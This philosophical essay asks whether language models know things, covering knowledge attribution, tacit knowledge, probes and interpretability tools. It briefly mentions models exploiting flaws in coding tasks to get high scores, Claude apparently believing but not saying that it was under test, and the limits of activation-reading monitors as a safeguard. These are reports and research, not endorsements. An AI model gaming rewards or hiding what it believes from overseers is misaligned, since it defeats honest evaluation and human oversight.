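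*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose, so these failures don't show that language models lack one. Yildirim and Paul's view, that models probably have partial worldly knowledge, fits the evidence better.

### Maps, abacuses and agents

In *LLMs don't know anything*, a 2024 reply to Yildirim and Paul, Goddu, Noë and Thompson deny that models have any knowledge. They observe that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. Both are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. In their view the same is true of language models, which perform our tasks rather than their own and give answers that are true and relevant only by our standards.

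But being a tool doesn't rule out having knowledge. People breed and train guide dogs for human purposes, and a guide dog can still know the way home. Goddu and colleagues would presumably answer that a dog also has needs and goals of its own. Their argument would then depend on goals, and they would need a further argument that knowing a fact requires having goals of one's own.

They also say that a model of something can't become the thing it models. This is true of a storm, since a computer simulation of one isn't wet, but a simulation of someone adding two numbers does add them. We would have to find out whether knowing is like adding in this respect.

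Their other main objection is that prediction can't lead to causal understanding. Someone who sees lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, over and over can predict that green follows red without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or what would change it. They hold that prediction alone never gives anyone the idea of making something happen, and that people develop this idea through their own and others' actions. They add that "instrumental knowledge" is a misleading name, because psychologists already use it for what an animal learns about the effects of its actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food.

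They are right that predicting a sequence isn't the same as understanding its cause. But a language model is trained on more than a sequence of lights. Its training text includes descriptions of how traffic lights work and what happens to them in a power cut, and people learn most of what they know about the causes of disease from similar descriptions. Grasping what a cause is might still require having acted. The developmental evidence that Goddu and colleagues cite supports this for humans, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to grasp it.

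Some models also learn from the results of what they do. A model can learn to exploit a flaw in a coding task because outputs that exploit it get high scores and training then adjusts the model's weights. This is at least somewhat like the rat and the lever. The theorem about agents is also relevant, since the probabilities it recovers concern the effects of the agent's own actions.

Goddu and colleagues even say that language models don't really do anything. That is hard to maintain about the coding agents of 2026, which edit files and run tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. A coding agent can be such a tool, so it performs tasks even if none of them are its own.

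Yildirim and Paul can therefore reply that their definition requires only abilities, which a system can have whether or not its goals are its own. This reply defends the claim that models have instrumental knowledge, but not the stronger claim that they know things as people do. Freire and colleagues likewise treat whether such systems have intentions or understanding as a separate question. The system that edits the files also combines a model with other software, so any knowledge that depends on acting might belong to the whole system rather than to the model.

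### Tacit knowledge

A system's abilities may not reveal whether it has learned a single fact or memorized many separate answers. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies described a kind of knowledge that depends on this difference. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies his account to language models.

Davies called it tacit knowledge. It falls between explicit knowledge, such as a sentence in a database that a program looks up, and merely behaving as a rule describes. A network that can tell cats from dogs behaves as though it followed the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats, but perhaps also as though it followed the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. To have tacit knowledge of one of these rules, it needs the right internal structure. Davies set three requirements:

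1. The inputs and outputs must represent something.
2. Where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a common cause inside the system must produce those outputs.
3. The inputs that share this pattern must also share a property that leads the system to process them in the same way.

Two toy networks show why the second requirement matters. Both answer "Ottawa" to three prompts about Canada and "Paris" to one about France. In network A, any of the three Canadian prompts switches on the same unit, which produces "Ottawa". In network B, each prompt has its own unit, and the three Canadian units each produce "Ottawa". The networks can't be told apart by their answers to these prompts, but if we rewire the unit that responds to the first prompt so that it produces "Toronto", network A changes its answer to all three Canadian prompts, while network B changes only its answer to the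 first.

| Prompt | Both networks before | Network A after | Network B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of Canada is | Ottawa | Toronto | Toronto |
| Canada's capital is | Ottawa | Toronto | Ottawa |
| Canada's seat of government is | Ottawa | Toronto | Ottawa |
| The capital of France is | Paris | Paris | Paris |

Only network A has tacit knowledge of Canada's capital. Network B has three links that happen to agree.

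Davies doubted that neural networks could meet the third requirement, because a network may represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that a model only needs to give similar vectors to inputs with similar meanings. For repeated words, the problem is smaller than it seems in a transformer, because "coffee" starts with the same vocabulary entry each time and context changes its vector only afterwards. Budding's weaker requirement matters more for synonyms and translations, which may have no tokens in common.

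Budding cites ROME's edits as evidence that real models meet the second requirement. As in network A, the edits usually carried over to paraphrases and didn't change answers about similar subjects. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because a fact may be spread over many layers. A more basic problem is that a successful edit doesn't show what produced the original answer.

A better test is to damage whatever produces the answer to one wording and see whether the answers to other wordings fail too. Chen and colleagues ran a test close to this one on Llama 3 8B. Disabling the neurons for one phrasing also affected the answers to rephrasings for some facts, as in network A, but had little effect on them for most facts, as in network B. By Davies's standard, the same model may therefore have tacit knowledge of some facts and only separate associations for others.

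Even a result like network B's isn't decisive, because the researchers might have disabled only the connection between one wording and a cause that all the wordings share. The evidence for tacit knowledge would be stronger if researchers could replace the same internal state under many wordings, including synonyms and translations, and change each answer in the same way without affecting other facts. The entity cells that Yona and colleagues found nearly meet this standard, but a cell for Barack Obama affects many facts about him, so it is a common cause of answers about a person rather than about a single fact.

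Budding sets aside the question of whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. The requirements don't mention truth, so network A would still meet them if it had always answered "Toronto". They are also easy to meet. A doorbell with buttons at the front and back doors meets the second if both buttons ring the same chime to indicate a visitor. Davies's account is most useful for telling whether a system uses one state to produce many answers, which we would want to know on almost any theory of knowledge.

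### Libraries and librarians

A library contains knowledge but, unlike a librarian, doesn't know anything. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) calls this view "bibliotechnism" and examines whether it can explain what models write.

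If the view is right, a model's words have only second-hand meaning. When a photocopier reproduces a page of a biography, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy refers to the poet because the biographer used it to refer to him. Models also write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can have second-hand meaning too. A program that randomly swaps the names in human sentences for other names might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false and perhaps new, but it is still meaningful because its words and structure come from people. Language models similarly get their words, and a tendency to combine them intelligibly, from their training text.

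New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name and state facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited that reference from the training text. It would be even harder to explain how a model could draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, because those parts wouldn't have existed until the model drew them.

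A defender of the library view could say that the reference comes from some other person involved. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

| Source of the reference | Their reply |
| --- | --- |
| People who gave feedback in training | Models without such training can probably do the task too |
| The model's creators | The same model could have been built just to measure how probable sentences are |
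| The user who wrote the prompt | A randomly generated prompt could have led to the same text |
| The reader | A reader could also understand a sentence that the wind had written in sand |

Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising candidate, but they find it simpler to suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationists hold that a system has an intention if attributing one to it explains its behavior well enough. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

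Their reply about the user is less convincing than the others. If a random process produced the prompt, it isn't obvious that "Marion Starlight" would refer to anyone. Hospital software that replaces patients' names with codes also creates new names for real people, and we explain this by what its designers and users want. The argument also needs models to do such tasks reliably, but Lederman and Mahowald describe only one exchange for the first task and only predict success at the second. We could test this by asking many more questions about Starlight and checking whether the answers remained true of Robespierre, including in a later conversation that gave only the new name and said that it stood for him.

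Even reliable success would show only that models have a limited kind of mind. Lederman and Mahowald note that rabbits and spiders have beliefs, and don't claim that models understand language. So even if the library view is wrong about what models are, it might still be right that much of what models write is second-hand.

### Discovery or a change of subject?

Yildirim and Paul suggest that language models have brought about a "Kuhnian moment", a revolution in our concept of knowledge like the scientific revolutions that Thomas Kuhn described. Azzouni (2020) argues that the strict conditions philosophers place on knowers hold only in special cases, and that we can equally attribute knowledge to children, animals, machines and simple devices. On this view, there is less need for a revolution, because a model, and perhaps a thermostat, could have knowledge in the ordinary sense.

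Discovering a kind is different from naming it. Mineralogists discovered that what people called jade was two different minerals, and the discovery would have been the same whatever names they chose. Tacit knowledge also marks a real difference, because it lets us predict whether changing a model's answer to one wording of a question will change its answers to other wordings. Instrumental knowledge does so to a lesser extent. It lets us predict that models will do poorly on rare wordings and precise simulations, but systems that work very differently inside could have the same abilities.

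Neither result shows that "knowledge" is the right name. Yildirim and Paul could agree with Goddu and colleagues about the outcome of every experiment and still disagree about whether to use the word. The choice matters because people draw inferences from it. If a pharmacist knows the usual dose of a drug, we expect her to notice a prescription for a hundred times as much. A model with only instrumental knowledge of the dose may state it correctly when asked and still copy the wrong number into a prescription, so a hospital would have to test for that error separately.

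## Can neural activations be knowledge?

Suppose a language model knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Phrases like "knowledge neuron" and "knowledge stored in the weights" suggest that this knowledge is a thing inside the network that researchers could in principle point to. This goes further than saying that the model knows the fact, because a model might know a fact even if no part of it *is* the knowledge.

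### The argument from identity

If a model's knowledge is a set of activations, then whatever is true of the knowledge must be true of the activations. This is the principle about things, as opposed to words, that bears Leibniz's name. But the two seem to differ in how long they last:

1. A model that knows the capital of Canada still knows it when it isn't processing a prompt.
2. At those times it has no activations.
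3. So its knowledge isn't its activations.

If we rejected the first step and said that an idle model knows nothing, we would also have to say that it gains and loses the same knowledge many times a day without learning or forgetting anything. We don't describe people that way. Aristotle's geometer, for example, still knows geometry while she sleeps.

Like Goldstein and Levinstein, David Chalmers places a network's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations (*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On this view, activations could be a model's judgment that Ottawa is the capital, even if they aren't its knowledge. The argument that activations aren't knowledge also doesn't cover facts that a model gets only from its prompt. If a user mentions that her dog's name is Biscuit, the weights never contain that fact, so if the model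 knows it, the knowledge is most likely in the activations.

Weights last, unlike activations, but any knowledge a model gains in training still seems to be different from its weights. Knowledge is factive, meaning that only what is true can be known. Suppose Canada moves its capital to Toronto tonight. Tomorrow nobody will know that Ottawa is the capital, because it won't be true, but the model's weights will be exactly the same.

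This doesn't follow, because the same reasoning would show that Ottawa isn't the capital of Canada. The city existed in 1850, when it wasn't the capital, but the city and the capital are the same thing today. Similarly, the weights could be knowledge now and stop being knowledge tonight. The example does show that nothing about the weights alone makes them knowledge. The philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar point about sunburn: two patches of red skin can be exactly alike, but only the one the sun caused is a sunburn. All this applies equally to brains, so it is not an objection to machines in particular.

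Another version of the argument rests on the same error as the one about Coriscus and the man in the mask. We can be sure that GPT-5 knows the capital of Canada without knowing what its weights are, but it doesn't follow that its knowledge and its weights are different things.

A better objection is that the weights can change while the knowledge stays the same. Engineers often round a model's weights to save memory. This changes nearly every number, but the model usually still answers "Ottawa". Two models with entirely different weights could also know the same fact. Many philosophers would therefore say that the weights *realize* the knowledge, meaning that the model has the knowledge by virtue of its weights, but the two aren't identical. Similarly, ink in a ledger once realized a bank balance of $100 and a pattern on a disk does so now, so the balance isn't identical to either.

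Knowledge depends on things outside the network, just as a bank balance depends on things outside the ledger, such as the bank's obligation to pay. Two models could both be disposed to answer "Italy" when asked where Luca Bellandi was born, but only the one that learned it from the interview would know. So the most plausible view is that the weights realize a belief, or at least a disposition to answer, and that its relation to the world makes it knowledge. Williamson would object to describing knowledge as belief with something added, but he also holds that whether someone knows depends partly on facts outside her head. On either account, searching a network can reveal at most the part of the knowledge that is inside it.

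### Can a neuron know anything?

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) that neuroscientists repeatedly committed what they called the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part". Neuroscientists wrote that the brain, or some region of it, believes, decides or interprets things. According to Bennett and Hacker, only a whole person or animal can do any of this, just as a clock keeps time but its spring doesn't. They thought "the brain knows" was senseless rather than false, because our grounds for saying that someone knows something are what she says and does, and a brain doesn't say or do anything.

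Daniel Dennett agreed that we should keep descriptions of people apart from descriptions of their parts, but thought it was sometimes acceptable to use psychological words for parts. We can credit a part with a simpler version of an ability, then explain how a whole made of many such parts has the full version. This is worthwhile if it helps us explain and predict behavior.

John Searle replied that Bennett and Hacker had confused our evidence for a mental state with the state itself. We find out from a woman's behavior that she is in pain, but the pain could still be a process in her brain.

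Neither reply gives much support to the idea that a neuron knows something. Searle's reply defends locating a state in a part, which is different from saying that the part is in that state. A pain can be in someone's brain without her brain being in pain. Dennett's reply would help only if we learned more from "this unit sort of knows that Dublin is the capital of Ireland" than from "when this unit is active, BERT is more likely to answer 'Dublin'". It is hard to see what more we would learn, since the unit produces one number and can't do anything else with the fact.

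But "knowledge neuron" can mean a unit that the model relies on when it shows what it knows, rather than a neuron that itself knows. Doctors similarly talk about the speech areas of the brain without thinking that those areas speak. On this reading, the term involves no fallacy, and whether such units exist is a question for experiments.

### Which whole would be the knower?

If only the whole can know, we still have to decide what the whole is. The weights alone are a file on a disk, which does nothing until a program runs it. Such a file is rather like an atlas, which contains information but knows nothing, so the running model is a better candidate.

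Another candidate is the character that a chatbot presents. If a user asks a chatbot to play a twelfth-century monk, the monk can't know anything about Canada, but the chatbot will name Canada's capital if asked after the role-play ends. It seems natural to say that the model knew the answer all along and the monk didn't, as we would with an actor. But the helpful assistant is also a character, which developers trained the model to play, and it is usually what we have in mind when we say that Claude or ChatGPT knows something.

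A chatbot with a search engine is a third candidate. If Canada's capital moved to Toronto, this system could give the right answer the same day, although its weights would still favor "Ottawa". Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the head. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries and automatically trusts. They say that Otto believes the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street even before he looks up the address. A file of notes that a chatbot keeps between conversations resembles Otto's notebook. The web as a whole doesn't, since the chatbot has never read or accepted most of its pages. Being able to look up the capital therefore isn't the same as already knowing it.

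The knower can differ from fact to fact. The running model is the best candidate for facts learned in training, because it stays the same when the character or the tools change. The larger system is a better candidate for facts a chatbot has saved in its notes. Bennett and Hacker would probably reject all of these candidates, since they held that psychological words apply only to living human beings and things that behave like them.

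To apply this to a particular answer, we need to know where the answer came from. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) mentions that Air Canada was liable for what its chatbot told a customer about refunds for bereaved travelers. Someone checking such an answer would want to know whether the model took it from a document in its prompt or recalled it from training.

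Brink and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model's answer came from its weights or from the prompt, using Wikipedia passages about thousands of people, places and things. They removed names the model could already recall, so that it had to answer from its weights, and left in names it couldn't recall, so that it had to answer from the prompt. Probes on three models scored up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

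### Information that nobody uses

The probes show that the models' activations contain information about the source of an answer, but not that the models themselves keep track of it. A tree's rings contain information about its age, but the tree doesn't know how old it is. Similarly, a blood sample can reveal an iron deficiency that the patient hasn't noticed.

A probe could succeed for at least three reasons. The model may use the information when it produces its answer, the information may be present but unused, or the probe may infer the answer from other information in the activations. Brink and colleagues checked for one form of the third possibility by training classifiers on the text of the passages alone. These scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording contained some information about the source, but much less than the activations did.

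John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more general check in 2019, which they called a control task. Suppose a probe learns to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. The researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label instead, such as 7 for "horse" wherever it occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. No model could have learned them, so a probe that does well must have memorized them. They then calculate

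selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

If a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and its high score is weak evidence about the model. A simpler probe that scores 96% and 70% gives much better evidence.

A probe's selectivity doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) found that models can encode properties of a sentence that make no difference to the task they were trained on. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it in the activations and see whether the output changes as they predicted. The experiments with Othello boards and with Dallas both did this, so they are stronger evidence than the probes alone.

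Interventions can mislead too. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using standard methods, found "brain activity" that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that the study of neural networks has the same problem. Probes, attribution methods and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

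A probe can often succeed on a random network because the network scrambles its input without erasing it, and the probe can recover enough of it. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. A researcher who claims to have found where a model stores the name of Canada's capital should at least show that the same method finds nothing similar in an untrained copy of the model.

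### Hidden knowledge

The distinction between decoding and use matters most when a probe finds the right answer and the model gives a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues call this "hidden knowledge". They measure knowledge by K, the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some scoring method that can use its activations gives a higher average K than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

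They tested three models with seven to nine billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. Their internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. This score was higher than the best external score for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average (as when K is 0.7 rather than 0.5). The average difference was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

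The example is a question to Gemma about which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs.

| Score | Highest-ranked answer | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of generating the answer | BMW (0.761) | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | BMW (0.873) | 2 of 8 |
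| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (0.980 each) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses (0.465) | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly, so by this definition Gemma knows the answer perfectly, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in its 1,000 attempts. But the probe gave every answer a probability below one half, which taken at face value means that each was more likely wrong than right. K doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the answers. A rule that prefers any company whose name appears in the question would also have ranked all eight pairs correctly. One perfect score therefore establishes little, though this rule can't explain the overall result because it wouldn't help with questions about spouses or authors.

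The researchers trained the probe on different questions, so it can't have learned from them who makes the B58. Information that favors the right answer must have come from Gemma's activations or from the words of the question and answer, which the activations also reflect. The experiment is closer to a multiple-choice test than to an open-ended question, because the researchers supply the answer and the probe only has to recognize it.

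People can also recognize answers they can't recall, and we often say they knew those answers. But a person who recognizes an answer can tell us so. The models did better when the researchers asked them whether an answer was correct than when they had to produce one, but they still did worse than the probe. So the models could use only some of the information.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list themselves, accuracy reached 32.0%. In those extra cases, the probe can pick out the right answer only after the researchers have supplied it. It seems safer to say that the model has information about the answer than that it secretly knows it. Gekhman and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test related facts, though someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France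 should also know that it is in France.

### What is a vector about?

If a model uses some internal state to answer "Ottawa", that state might mean only that the word "Ottawa" is likely to come next, rather than that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. The two go together in training, so a probe can't easily separate them.

Budding describes a simple case of this problem. An image model was good at recognizing horses, but researchers discovered that every horse picture in its data had the same watermark, and the model was responding to the watermark. Its internal state had correlated perfectly with horses without being about them. The researchers could determine which feature the model was responding to by using pictures that had only the horse or only the watermark.

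A good model answers "Ontario" when asked which province contains Canada's capital, without having to write "Ottawa". If researchers found that it uses the same internal state for Ottawa to answer this question, to plan a trip to the Canadian parliament and to answer in French, it would be hard to argue that the state concerns only the next word. The Dallas experiment is a small example, because the state for Texas helped produce "Austin" although the model never wrote "Texas".

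How much such evidence matters depends on what gives a state its meaning. The evidence about Ontario and the trip to parliament matters most if a state's meaning depends on the inferences it supports. Someone who thinks meaning depends on what the state was selected for could object that training selected it for predicting words, whatever else it does. The usual reply is that the state may predict words by keeping track of cities.

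Finding a state about Ottawa still isn't enough, because Ottawa isn't a proposition. Chalmers distinguishes *conceptual* interpretability, which identifies the concepts active in a system, from *propositional* interpretability, which identifies its attitudes to propositions. The concepts of Ottawa, Canada and capital could all be active whether a model is processing "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", "Ottawa isn't the capital of Canada" or "Suppose Ottawa weren't the capital of Canada".

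A proposition also needs its parts in the right arrangement. A model that reads "Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist" has to track who does which job. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built probes that recover this pairing, and the probes still worked when the researchers rewrote the sentences as short stories or translated them into Spanish. However, the facts were all in the prompt, and the probes could recover only a fixed list of relations.

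Even identifying a whole proposition in a model does not show what attitude the model takes toward it. A model could believe that Toronto is the capital of Canada, suppose it for the sake of argument, or aim to persuade a user of it. Chalmers therefore proposes the long-term goal of "thought logging", a system that records a model's most important attitudes as they change. An example entry might be "judges, with probability 0.97, that Ottawa is the capital of Canada".

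He allows for *generalized* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind, so even a thermostat could have them. This lets researchers proceed without first deciding whether models have minds. It also means that an entry in the log wouldn't show that the model believes or knows anything in the ordinary sense.

### What researchers can read now

Many current tools find concepts. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report improving it in *Circuits Updates*. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If this is right, it removes a major obstacle to reading networks, but a neuron that clearly responds to Ottawa would still show only that Ottawa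 has come up.

The nearest thing to a thought log is a method from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Two copies of a model learn together. One turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of English, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from those paragraphs alone. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. A description therefore counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The researchers measure this with

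score = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean vector)

Always guessing the average vector would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

They then tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behavior. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the next one, the description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was planning its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time.

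This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, but they can get details wrong. For a text about a dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. A description can also score well by helping the second copy rebuild the vector, even if it doesn't say what the vector means. The descriptions are complete sentences because a language model wrote them, so we can't assume that the vector had the structure of a sentence.

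Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that researchers were testing it. Because they consider a model's underlying beliefs unobservable, they checked this claim indirectly. Their descriptions of Claude's activations mentioned testing more often for real tests than for ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This supports the claim that the activations carry information about how much a conversation looks like a test. Attributing belief to the model would require more, such as evidence that this information affects what it does across many situations.

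These questions have become practical. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

Part of Lindsey's reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. When a model does something it shouldn't, investigators often need to know what it was "thinking", which usually means asking about a proposition, such as whether the model mistook a real website for a simulated one. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

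### Choosing the words

Since the evidence comes in different strengths, it helps to have words of different strengths for it.

| Wording | What it commits the speaker to | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The activations carry information about the capital | Someone who saw them could make a better guess about the capital | Whether the model uses the information |
| The activations encode the capital | A particular method can recover it from them | Whether the model does anything similar |
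| The model uses this state to answer | Changing the state changes the answer as predicted | What the state means |
| The model represents Ottawa as the capital | It has a state with that content, which could have been mistaken | Whether it believes this or only supposes it |
| The model is disposed to answer "Ottawa" | It would give this answer to a stated range of prompts | What goes on inside it |
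| The model knows that Ottawa is the capital | This is true, and the model's hold on it isn't luck | Which parts of the model are responsible |

The exact wording of these phrases matters. Saying that something carries information *about* the capital of Canada is a weak claim, but for the philosopher Fred Dretske, nothing can carry the information *that* Toronto is the capital, because that is false. Saying that a model "encodes" a fact assumes some way of decoding it. For Calderon and colleagues, a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in a suitable context, whereas in work on probes the word usually means that a classifier can read the fact from the activations. A model could meet either definition without meeting the other.

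The phrase "is disposed to answer" needs a stated range of conditions. A model that names Ottawa as Canada's capital in English may not do so in another language, and a model that usually answers correctly may answer differently when it plays a character. The phrase is also the right one to use for a closed model such as GPT-5, because outside researchers can't examine its activations.

In Dai and colleagues' experiment on BERT, setting certain neurons to zero made the model less likely to answer "Dublin" when asked for the capital of Ireland. Anyone with a copy of BERT can check this result without a theory of knowledge or a theory of storage, but we need both to claim that these neurons store the knowledge that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.
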